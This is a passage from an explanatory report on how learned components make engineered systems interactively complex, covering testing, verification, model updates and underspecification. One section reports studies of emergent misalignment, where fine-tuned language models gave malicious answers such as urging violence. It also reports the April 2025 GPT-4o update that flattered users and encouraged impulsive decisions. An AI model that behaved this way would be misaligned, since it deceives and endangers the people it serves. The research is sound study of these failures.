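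The rule is valuable because testing every combination of a few settings is much cheaper than testing everything. With *k* settings that each have *v* possible values, the number of combinations of *t* settings is

C(*k*, *t*) × *v*ᵗ

where C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* settings from *k*. For 20 on/off settings there are 190 pairs with four combinations each, or 760 in all. For groups of six, there are 38,760 groups with 64 combinations each, or 2,480,640. That is more than the 1,048,576 ways to set all 20 switches, because the groups overlap. The overlap is also what makes the method practical, since a single test covers one combination from every one of the 38,760 groups. In principle 64 tests might be enough, and Kuhn and colleagues suggest that real test sets may need two or three times the theoretical minimum.

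A prompt might contain 1,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That length alone is manageable, because the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings, but each position can hold any token in the model's vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, covering every pair of tokens would take at least 50,000², or 2.5 billion, prompts. Covering every group of six tokens would take at least 50,000⁶, or about 1.6 × 10²⁸, prompts. Running them at a million a second would take roughly 500 trillion years, and nearly all of them would be gibberish.

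Testers of conventional software reduce such numbers by grouping values that the program should treat alike, for example by testing one low altitude and one high one. For a language model, nobody has a reliable list of which wordings can be grouped this way. Word order matters too, and Kuhn and colleagues warn that their method may work less well where the sequence of events matters. A tester also has to know the correct response to each prompt, which is often a matter of judgment.

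None of this shows that language model failures need more conditions than other software failures. A single odd phrase might cause one. But someone testing prompts can't say which combinations are covered, as a tester can after trying every pair of settings in a medical device.

### Interactions inside a network

Researchers have also measured how inputs combine inside trained networks. A common tool is the Harsanyi interaction, which comes from a 1963 paper on bargaining by the economist John Harsanyi. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, define it by hiding some of a network's inputs and recording how its output changes. For a set of inputs *S*, the interaction is

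*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) × [*v*(*T*) − *v*(∅)]

Here *T* runs through every subset of *S*, and |*S*| and |*T*| are the numbers of inputs in each set. The term *v*(*T*) is the network's output when every input outside *T* is hidden, and *v*(∅) is its output when all inputs are hidden. The alternating signs subtract the effects already accounted for by smaller groups of inputs.

Suppose a network rates film reviews, and its score is 0 when the words "not" and "good" are both hidden. Showing "good" alone gives +2, showing "not" alone gives −1, and showing both gives −2. If the two words acted separately, their effects would add up to +1, so the interaction between them is −2 − 1 = −3. The order of an interaction here is the number of inputs in the set, so this one has order two.

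Ten words have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible subsets, and each might have its own effect. Ren and colleagues picked 10 words from each of 1,000 sentences and tested three language models. On average, only about 30 to 50 of the 1,024 interactions had an appreciable effect. They also proved that interactions are sparse if very high-order interactions are absent, the network's average confidence rises as it receives more of the input, and its confidence doesn't collapse when part of the input is hidden. Between 84 and 90 percent of the sentences met the condition on rising confidence. The rest had more interactions, but still only about 43 to 80 on average.

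The researchers also list cases where the result fails, such as judging whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones. This is the same problem as the lamp with 20 switches.

*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, August 2026) extended the work to more networks, including image classifiers and newer language models. It also included "or" interactions, which take effect if any one of several inputs is present. Each network averaged between 10.2 and 79.1 significant interactions, out of about 2,000 possible interactions in most of the networks. When the researchers hid different inputs, a formula with only the 100 strongest interactions reproduced almost all the variation in the outputs (*R*² = 0.997).

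The number of significant interactions stayed roughly the same across one family of language models ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. By this measure at least, the largest model was not noticeably more interactive than the smallest, despite having 28 times as many parameters.

The low-order interactions were also more dependable. Zhang and colleagues trained a second image network on different data and checked which interactions appeared in both networks. More than 70 percent of the effect of single inputs carried over, compared with about a third for groups of six. High-order interactions grew stronger late in training, when the network began to overfit, or learn quirks of its training examples. If unplanned interactions are a danger, these high-order ones seem a sensible place to look.

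There are good reasons to be cautious about the small totals. Each test used only nine or 10 inputs, often chosen by hand, whereas a real prompt may contain thousands of tokens. The 2026 method also searches for the sparsest formula that fits, so it favors short lists, although the formula still has to match the outputs closely. Different inputs can also involve different interactions. For one network that classified motorbikes, a list of the 100 most common interactions covered only 68.7 percent of the significant ones in a typical example. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is "not fully equivalent to the true function" of the network.

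A related study's results may be compatible with these findings, although they seem to conflict. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks represent low-order and high-order interactions strongly and those in between weakly. However, they use "order" to mean the number of other inputs visible when they measure the effect of a pair. An interaction among three words therefore counts fully toward a pair's high-order score, because the third word is among the visible inputs. The three studies share several researchers, including Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, so work by an unconnected group would be welcome.

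Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2024), at the University of Texas at Arlington and NIST, tried to apply the interaction rule to machine learning more directly. They found that a subset of the input features was enough to determine most predictions on three standard datasets. But the models were logistic regression, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) and support vector machines, so the result isn't evidence about neural networks.

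All these studies explain a model's outputs, most of which may be good. An accident could depend on a rare interaction that barely affects the average fit, or on what another part of the system does with the output. To compare networks with conventional software, researchers would need to take a record of network failures and count the conditions that triggered each one, as Kuhn and colleagues did with medical devices and web browsers.

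## Specifications and reasoning about one component at a time

Engineers don't usually find interactions by counting parts. They compare specifications, which say which outputs of a component are correct for which inputs, whatever happens inside it. One argument that learned components make systems more interactively complex runs as follows:

1. Engineers foresee interactions by combining the specifications of the components.
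2. Learned components have no specifications, because people use learning where nobody can write one.
3. So more interactions go unforeseen when a system contains learned components.

Kästner and colleagues supply much of the reasoning behind this argument, although their own conclusion is milder.

### How specifications combine

In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas proposed a way to divide programs into modules, which became known as information hiding. Each module should hide a design decision that is likely to change, such as how it stores a list of customers. Other modules use it only through a fixed interface, so a programmer can change the storage method without reading or altering the rest of the program. Modular reasoning means predicting what a system will do from its components' specifications, without looking inside the components.

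A precise specification often has a precondition, which states what must be true of the input, and a postcondition, which states what will then be true of the output. For a square-root routine, the precondition might be that the input is zero or more, and the postcondition that the output squared equals the input, within a small rounding error. Two components fit together if the first one's postcondition guarantees the second one's precondition. The number conversion on Ariane 5 had a precondition that its input would never exceed 32,767, which held for Ariane 4's flight path but not for Ariane 5's.

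Kästner and colleagues compare a program that prepares tax returns with one that writes captions for images. In the tax program, one component calculates income, another calculates deductions and a third writes out the return. For any taxpayer, the return is either right or wrong. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault lies with the income component, and anyone can confirm this by checking each component's output against the input it received.

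The captioner, which Besmira Nushi and colleagues studied in 2017, also has three components. A detector looks for 1,000 kinds of object and gives each a confidence score. A language model then writes 500 plausible sentences with the detected words, and a ranker compares the sentences with the image and picks one. For a photo of a baby-shower "cake" made of diapers, the system chose "A blender sitting on top of a cake." The detector had reported, with low confidence, a blender that wasn't there. The language model had ranked the sentence 108th of 500, but the ranker picked it. All three components contributed to the mistake, but there is no rule for how much doubt about an object the ranker may ignore, so it is hard to say which was at fault.

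### Why accuracy scores don't combine

Without a specification, developers usually judge a learned component by its accuracy on test examples. Suppose two components are each right on 95 of the same 100 cases. If they fail on the same five cases, both are right on 95. If they fail on different cases, both are right on only 90. More generally, if the components have error rates *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, the share of cases in which all of them are right lies between

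1 − (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) and 1 − (the largest *e*)

with a minimum of zero.

| Components, each 95% accurate | All right if no failures overlap | All right if failures are independent | All right if failures coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90.3% | 95% |
| 3 | 85% | 85.7% | 95% |
| 18 | 10% | 39.7% | 95% |

The last row uses Kästner and colleagues' count of the models in Apollo. The individual scores are not enough to tell where in the range a system falls. A system can also give a good answer when one of its components is wrong. For example, Kästner and colleagues suggest that the captioner's ranker may have learned to compensate for the detector's usual mistakes.

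Even these bounds fail if testers gave the second component cleaner inputs than it gets in use. For example, a detector might draw boxes around pedestrians, and a second model might use the boxes to predict who will step into the road. Testers count a box as right if it covers most of the person, and the detector scores 95 percent. The second model also scores 95 percent, but on hand-drawn boxes. If the detector's boxes usually cut off the feet, they still count as right, but the second model was never trained or tested on boxes like them. It might be right 95 percent of the time or 20 percent, and we couldn't determine which from the two test scores.

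A specification covers every input that meets its precondition, so it applies no matter which of those inputs another component supplies. An accuracy score describes performance on one particular mix of inputs. Connecting the component to a different source of inputs changes that mix, so the score may no longer apply.

Conventional programs also give wrong answers, and the same arithmetic applies to them. But engineers would treat a wrong tax return as a bug to fix, even if the program got 98 percent of returns right. They expect a captioner to give some wrong answers, and correcting one component may not improve the caption. In one of Nushi's examples, the correction made the caption worse.

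### Specifications in conventional software

A tax program is an unusually well-specified example. Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that working programmers almost never see the complete, formal specifications found in textbooks. Most specifications are informal, cover only part of a component's behavior, and may omit its side effects or memory use. Some components have no written specification.

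The programming language Python has a reference manual but no precise definition. As Andrews and Zhang (2026) explain in *Formalizing CPython*, its definition in practice is the behavior of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. They had AI agents translate CPython's functions into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Reviewing agents have accepted 4,071 functions so far, and the work has led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of the reported bugs let ordinary Python code crash CPython or corrupt its memory.

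Errors are harder to find when the rules they break are unwritten. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work. These bugs rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect.

Users may also come to depend on behavior that no specification mentions. Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, observed that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, which programmers call Hyrum's law. Suppose a library returns search results in alphabetical order and another program relies on that order, although the library's documentation doesn't promise it. A faster version then returns the results in a different order. The new version still meets its specification, but the other program breaks because a detail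 meant to stay hidden inside the module had in effect become part of its interface.

Two clear specifications can still conflict, as the telephone features did. On a WordPress blog, one plugin might replace the text "[:weather:]" with a forecast, while another turns ":]" into a smiling face. If the smiley plugin runs first, it destroys the end of the weather marker, and the forecast never appears. Components can also interact through their physical surroundings. Kästner and colleagues quote the software researcher Michael Jackson as saying that "the physical world has no compositionality." In an automated house, for example, warm air from the heater can blow through the ceiling fan and out of a window that another controller has opened.

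Engineers don't foresee every interaction in conventional software by combining specifications, and they often have no complete specifications to combine. Kästner and colleagues conclude that this problem is not fundamentally new, though machine learning may make it worse. They still see an important difference, which is that engineers can in principle write a specification for ordinary code when they need one, and then use it to decide which component is at fault.

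Engineers can also limit the damage from interactions they haven't foreseen. In a self-driving car, the cruise control, the emergency braking system and the map may give different speeds, so designers can make the car always use the lowest. This works whether the speeds come from written rules or neural networks. It weakens the argument that missing specifications lead to more accidents. But Kästner and colleagues argue from examples and don't count how many interactions engineers miss with each kind of component.

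### Networks with specifications

The tax and caption examples differ in task as well as in type of component. Nobody can say exactly what makes a good caption, so a captioner with hand-written rules would also lack a full specification. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), if we could define correctness precisely, we probably wouldn't need a neural network.

ACAS Xu is an exception because its lookup table gave the required advisory for each situation, so the networks had a detailed specification before training. But Boniol and colleagues compared the networks with the table and found that they often didn't match it when it called for a turn. An engineer who used the table to predict the aircraft's behavior would therefore sometimes be wrong.

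When nobody can write a full specification, a partial one can still help. An ACAS Xu network can never recommend a climb, because it only scores five advisories, none of which is a climb. The code around a network can enforce other rules, as Apollo's does when it discards traffic lights with a negative area. Developers can also state invariants (rules that must always hold), such as that a lending model must not use an applicant's race. Model cards, which describe a model's purpose and test results, are looser. Kästner and colleagues think such documents could help engineers reason about how some models will combine, but a model card doesn't guarantee the right output for any particular input.

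### How far neural network verification reaches

Researchers can prove some properties of a trained network for every input in a given range. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares tools that do this. Each problem consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit, and the tool must either prove that the postcondition holds whenever the precondition does or find an input that violates this. A well-known property for ACAS Xu is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

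The leading tools calculate the range of values that each unit can take. For example, a unit might compute max(0, 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂), where *x*₁ is between 1 and 2 and *x*₂ is between 0 and 1. The total inside the brackets then lies between −1 and 4, so the output lies between 0 and 4. The tool repeats this calculation layer by layer up to the final output.

In its simplest form, this method produces ranges that are too wide, because it ignores how the units' values are related. If a later unit subtracts two values that are always equal, the result is always 0, but a tool that tracks only each value's range, 0 to 4, must allow for anything from −4 to 4. To narrow the ranges, the tool divides the problem into cases, such as one where a unit's total is positive and one where it isn't. An ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, so there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, although good tools can usually rule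 out huge groups of them at once.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the winning tool solved 2,575 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a violation in 1,082. Networks across the whole competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but the problems for the larger ones were narrow. For the largest, an image classifier, the properties concerned changes to the pixels of particular images. Another set concerned indoor robots whose cameras moved by distances such as a hundredth of a millimeter. One set required properties to hold across a system's whole range of states, but its networks had only about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

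Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are especially hard to verify. For one set of problems in a verification competition, researchers shrank image transformers to two or three layers, and these networks classified only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. The competition also included a network of about 4,000 parameters that sorts sentences into two classes, but the proofs don't cover the separate language model that first converts the sentences into numbers. Kaulen and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem. They found violations that appeared on one kind of hardware and disappeared on another because of rounding.

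Researchers continue to extend these methods. The next year's report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), cites new work on graph neural networks, which process data about linked items. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) spreads the calculation across many processors, using techniques from large language model training.

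Language models present a further difficulty because the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of 10 tokens, and a tool that can only query the model may have to try them all. Tools that read the weights can handle many inputs at once, but the paper argues that proofs are practical only when the allowed inputs have a compact description, such as a grammar.

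Many of the properties that researchers prove about neural networks are much weaker than correctness. A proof that small changes to an image never alter its label doesn't show that the label is right.

### Machine-checked proofs for ordinary libraries

Meanwhile, AI is making conventional software much easier to verify. In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem announced that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), a Google project that tests software by running it on many generated inputs and watching for crashes.

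Each test already contained a simple specification, that the program should not crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how the project turned the tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that these held for every input up to a set size, whereas the tests had tried only a sample. The proofs cover 239 test programs and inputs under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

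The proof for a program with 18,000 machine instructions was about 600,000 lines long, or 33 lines per instruction. Nobody has to read the proof, because a much smaller program checks it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had argued that this makes proofs one of the best uses for language models. If a model makes something up, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

The proofs apply to programs on a simulated RISC-V processor and leave out multithreading, libraries that load while a program runs, and hardware faults. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, as Anthropic acknowledged (quoted in Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Leip's company, Zellic, and its partner V12 have since proved a security property of a complete x86 program, though they assume one specific processor and no outside interference.

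Proofs about memory errors are relevant to interactive complexity because modules in the same program often share memory. A module that writes past the end of its own data can alter another module's data, even if the two modules do unrelated things. This is a software version of proximity on Perrow's list. A proof that a library never makes this mistake rules out one unplanned way for it to affect other modules.

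But such proofs would not have prevented the Mars Polar Lander accident. Its program ran without crashing but shut down the engines too early. A proof could have caught that error only by checking the program against the rule about touchdown readings that nobody had copied into the software requirements.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specification becomes the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification services, but they cite an independent benchmark in which leading AI models wrote specifications for real systems. The specifications scored nearly 100 percent on syntax but only about 46 percent on whether they matched the code.

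A proof can also succeed because the specification is too weak. In Andrews and Zhang's project, the agents at first proved statements such as "if this function returns a number, the number is at least zero," which is also true of a function that always crashes. When a reviewer rechecked this early work, fewer than half of the functions it examined passed. The reviewer now checks for every proof whether a broken version of the function could meet the same specification.

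### Whether cheaper proofs widen the gap

Reducing the effort that proofs take probably widens the gap between conventional and learned components, but unevenly. It helps most with properties that are the same for every program, such as never crashing, because engineers can check these without deciding what the program is for. The code that runs a neural network is conventional software, so engineers could verify it in the same way. But a proof that the ACAS Xu code never crashes would not show when it will advise a turn.

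Conventional software also benefits when someone has already specified what a program should do. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. No such standard exists for a good caption, and better proof-writing would not create one.

Python is an intermediate case. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the language and a proof that it follows CPython's rules. OpenNET reports that the interpreter and CPython behaved identically on 99.95 percent of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. Despite the proof, they differed on roughly 850 programs, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases.

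Proofs about conventional code can also establish limits on what a learned component can affect. seL4 is a small operating system kernel, the core that controls which programs can reach one another's data, with about 8,700 lines of code. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on seL4's verification, completed a proof that the kernel keeps applications isolated from one another on 64-bit ARM processors, under a published list of assumptions. If those assumptions held, a neural network running on seL4 could not corrupt the memory of an isolated navigation program, even if nobody had specified what the network should do. However, seL4 would still deliver the network's intended output, including advice that would turn a drone the wrong way.

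## Changes in one place that alter behaviour elsewhere

A proof about a component holds for one version of it, but engineers keep retraining models, replacing sensors and installing updates. A learned system is entangled if changing one thing in it also changes others that the engineers meant to keep fixed. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Google, sums up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything." If engineers change the values of one input and retrain a model, the weights on all its other inputs may change too. The same can happen when they add or remove an input, choose different training data or adjust the training settings.

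### A model with two inputs

Suppose a shop predicts its ice-cream sales from the temperature and the hours of sunshine. Both inputs measure how far a day is from the average, in standard deviations, and their correlation is 0.8. A day that is one unit hotter than average is therefore typically 0.8 units sunnier. From past sales, the training program arrives at

sales = 3 × temperature + 2 × sunshine

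where sales are also relative to the average. Then the sunshine sensor breaks, and the shop retrains the model without it. The weight on temperature rises from 3 to 3 + (0.8 × 2) = 4.6, because temperature now has to stand in for the sunshine that usually comes with it. If a programmer had written the formula by hand and deleted the second term, the first weight would still be 3.

The new model captures about 94 percent of the variation the old one did, so a test of average error would show little wrong. But on a hot, overcast day, with temperature one unit above average and sunshine one unit below, the old model predicts 3 − 2 = 1 and the new one predicts 4.6.

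Changing an input's units can have a similar effect. Suppose a new sensor reports sunshine in units ten times as large, so each reading is a tenth of what it was. If training minimizes only the average squared error, the sunshine weight becomes ten times larger and nothing else changes. But many training programs also penalize large weights. With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, the temperature weight is 2.7 with the old sensor and 4.1 with the new one. Sunshine now needs a larger weight to have the same effect on the output, which increases the penalty, so the trained model relies more on temperature.

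Anyone can compare two versions of this formula, but an engineer could not tell which advice had changed by comparing the weights of an ACAS Xu network before and after retraining.

### Correcting one part of a captioning system

Correcting one component can also make the whole system worse, even if nobody retrains anything. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, tested this on the captioning system from the previous section, which has an object detector, a language model and a ranker. For 1,000 images, they paid online workers to correct one component's output at a time. The workers fixed the detector's list of objects and activities, removed clumsy or implausible sentences from the language model's output, or chose the best of the ranker's top ten captions. The researchers then ran the rest of the system on the corrected output and had workers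 rate the new captions.

| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Object detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting components separately is a practical way to work out how much each one contributed to a mistake. The results surprised the system's designers, who had expected improvements to the detector to help most. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting everything, so on average the components' faults did not interact much.

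Individual captions were less predictable. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer, and the system produced the caption "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer." When workers corrected the list, the new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear on top of a keyboard, although there was no person in the picture. According to Nushi and colleagues, the language model rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and so added a person. With only the activities corrected, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8 to 57.1 percent, though a difference that small could be chance.

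One general cause is that later components adapt to the mistakes of earlier ones. If a thermometer always reads two degrees too high, a model trained on its readings learns to allow for the error. When somebody repairs the thermometer, the model still makes the allowance, so its predictions are now wrong. Sculley and colleagues warn about such silent corrections, which are especially hard to trace when one team owns the signal and another owns the model. Some teams may not know that a model uses their output.

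The teddy bear caption probably has a simpler explanation, which is that the detector's mistake had been hiding a weakness in the language model. Kästner and colleagues note that in conventional software, too, fixing one bug can expose another that the first had suppressed. In their tax program, an engineer could have found the second bug by testing the component that contained it against its specification, but the language model has no specification to test against.

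### Updates that break what used to work

Developers usually judge a new version of a model by its average accuracy, which can rise even as the model starts to fail on cases it used to handle. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these cases negative flips. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted them in updates to several open language models. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, accuracy on 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions rose by 2.1 percentage points. Qwen3 correctly answered about 430 questions that Qwen2.5 had missed, but it got 365 (29 percent) of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly wrong. For example, when asked to pick the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the expected answer, the blue whale, and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

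The share of correct answers that became wrong after an update varied widely with the task. On school math problems, which both Qwen models could mostly solve, only 31 of 1,196 correct answers became wrong. On harder math problems, 248 of the Mistral model's 449 correct answers became wrong after an update, even though its overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points. *MUSCLE* (2024), which examined earlier updates, found that more correct answers became wrong when the new version was only slightly better than the old one.

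Some of these losses are probably due to chance. The old Qwen model got only about 42 percent of the exam questions right, and the flips were concentrated among its least confident answers. A model that guesses will get some questions right that its successor misses. Retraining the same network from a different random starting point can also change individual answers. Sheng and Lu tested fairly small models, released between 2023 and 2025, without step-by-step reasoning modes, so today's leading models may lose far fewer correct answers.

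A classifier scores each possible answer, and if the top two scores are nearly equal, a slight shift can change which answer it picks. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a training method that preserves the gaps between scores when developers add new categories. The method reduces negative flips, which are errors on inputs that the old model classified correctly, but the model may learn the new categories less well.

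A negative flip can spread through a system if another program relied on the old answer, much as programs come to rely on undocumented details of a library. Sheng and Lu tried to limit the damage by sending the riskiest 10 percent of requests back to the old model. This clearly improved accuracy in only one of three trials, because the old model also got some of those requests wrong. Sending requests back to the old model also makes the system more complex, as would the proposed safety net for ACAS Xu.

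### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also change behavior that has no obvious connection to the training examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small, specialized set of examples, in this case code with undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. A version fine-tuned on secure code did not. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a later version of their study in January 2026.

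The rate depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report a rate of 20 percent on eight questions that Betley's team had selected for their interesting answers, but 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that in the original experiment, most of the effect disappeared when the prompts presented the same insecure code as educational. This suggests that the model had picked up on the intentions that the examples implied. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, propose that fine-tuning strengthens a malicious "persona" already present in the model, which would then affect its answers on every subject.

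Later experiments confirm the effect but show that it is inconsistent across models and training runs. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. Three others became misaligned once. In one test, the models had to finish a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed them. A model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, whereas the same model trained on insecure code wrote that it would track the person down and shoot them.

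Fine-tuning on harmful advice seems to have a stronger effect than fine-tuning on insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmful medical, financial or sports advice led to misaligned answers on 27–35 percent of unrelated prompts. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers in one 70-billion-parameter model from zero to about 41 percent.

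Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open models on 13 training sets. They tested for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception and discrimination, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training. If *r* is the rate of a behavior before fine-tuning and *r*′ is the rate afterwards, their measure is

(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

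A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means every counted response showed the behavior. The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Control models, trained on the same prompts with good answers, hardly changed. The two newest models were the least affected, but the fine-tuning method reached only part of the Qwen network, which may explain its low score. Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size.

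Some of the variation comes from details of the training data that should not matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but the effect depended largely on differences in response length. This sensitivity is a reason to be cautious about any single reported rate, and it is also what one would expect of an entangled system.

Engineers can sometimes keep the effect of training narrow by stopping it early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training on insecure code. On average, the affected models had learned 93 percent of the task before they became misaligned. In five of seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the problem and kept at least 90 percent of the skill. But when models were trained on reckless medical advice, misalignment came much earlier, and no stopping point did both. Zhang,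 Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) tried different learning schedules and found none that fitted the training examples as closely while leaving the model much better aligned. Early stopping may therefore work partly because the model learns the task less thoroughly.

### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

These experiments mostly used training examples chosen to be harmful. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in which every change was intended as an improvement, but the model became sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them. This update included changes to the use of user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial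 by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A reward signal is a score that training uses to make some responses more likely than others. One new reward signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers.

Two individually harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. Two changes each move a tenth of the total weight from the main signal to user approval.

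| Weight on main signal | Weight on user approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (original) | 0.1 | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| 0.8 (either change alone) | 0.2 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.7 (both changes) | 0.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Training still favors the frank answer when either change is made alone, and favors flattery only when both are made. Testing each change separately would miss the effect.

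The combined model looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. The problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removes the changes one at a time, so an interaction among them is plausible but unproven.

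### The same problems in conventional code

Conventional code also has hidden dependencies, and updates often break things that used to work. Sculley and colleagues mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code behaved unexpectedly. They base their case against machine learning on experience at Google and don't count how often changes cause trouble in each kind of system.

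Standard programming tools can list which pieces of code depend on which others, but similar tools for tracing data are much less common. Editing one function leaves the text of every other function unchanged, so a programmer can look for side effects in the code that uses it. Retraining can alter all of a model's weights at once, so engineers have to look for side effects by testing.

Engineers can avoid much of this by freezing a model, which keeps its weights the same however long it runs. Sculley and colleagues recommend freezing unstable inputs as well, until engineers have checked the new version. Frozen inputs go out of date and somebody has to maintain several versions, but keeping old versions makes repairs easier. OpenAI could undo its update without knowing which part of it had caused the flattery, while the AWS engineers had to restore missing records by hand. However, companies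 that use a model over the internet may not control when the provider changes it.

### One component or several

Perrow was concerned with parts that affect one another while a system is running. Emergent misalignment develops inside one model during training, and by the time anybody uses the model, it is a single faulty part. On that view it is a component failure, like a valve made from a badly mixed alloy, even if its cause is complicated. The same applies to GPT-4o's flattery. The training process can itself be seen as a system, made up of data, reward signals and the people adjusting them. It has the interacting controls that Perrow associated with interactive complexity, because strengthening one reward signal weakens the others. That makes the process of building models interactively complex, but a product that contains one finished, frozen model does not have those interactions.

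The captioning errors and the repaired thermometer are better examples of what Perrow meant, because one component's output disrupts another. Sculley and colleagues describe another case, in which one model chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews. Improving the first model changes what visitors click on, and those clicks may change how the second behaves after its next update. The teams responsible for the two models may not know that they are connected. Two sets of hand-written rules could also affect each other through visitors' behaviour, but neither set would change until a programmer rewrote it.

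In ACAS Xu, an engineer who finds a bad entry in the lookup table can change that entry alone. Correcting one of the 45 neural networks means retraining it, which could alter its advice in situations that nobody meant to change. The other 44 networks have their own weights, so their advice for any given situation would stay the same. Retraining a single end-to-end driving network to handle traffic lights better, however, could also change how it responds to pedestrians.

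## Equally accurate models that diverge after deployment

Retraining can change how a model behaves even when engineers keep the data, network design and settings the same. A number called the seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the examples, so runs with different seeds produce different models. These models may do equally well in every test their developers run, then behave differently on inputs the tests left out. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to underspecification, which means that the training process can return many models with equal held-out accuracy but different behavior elsewhere.

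### What underspecification means

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of photos that mostly show birds in nature and cars in cities. A model can sort these photos by the shape of the object or by the background. Either method works on held-out photos from the same source, and the two give different answers only on unusual photos, such as one of a bird in a street.

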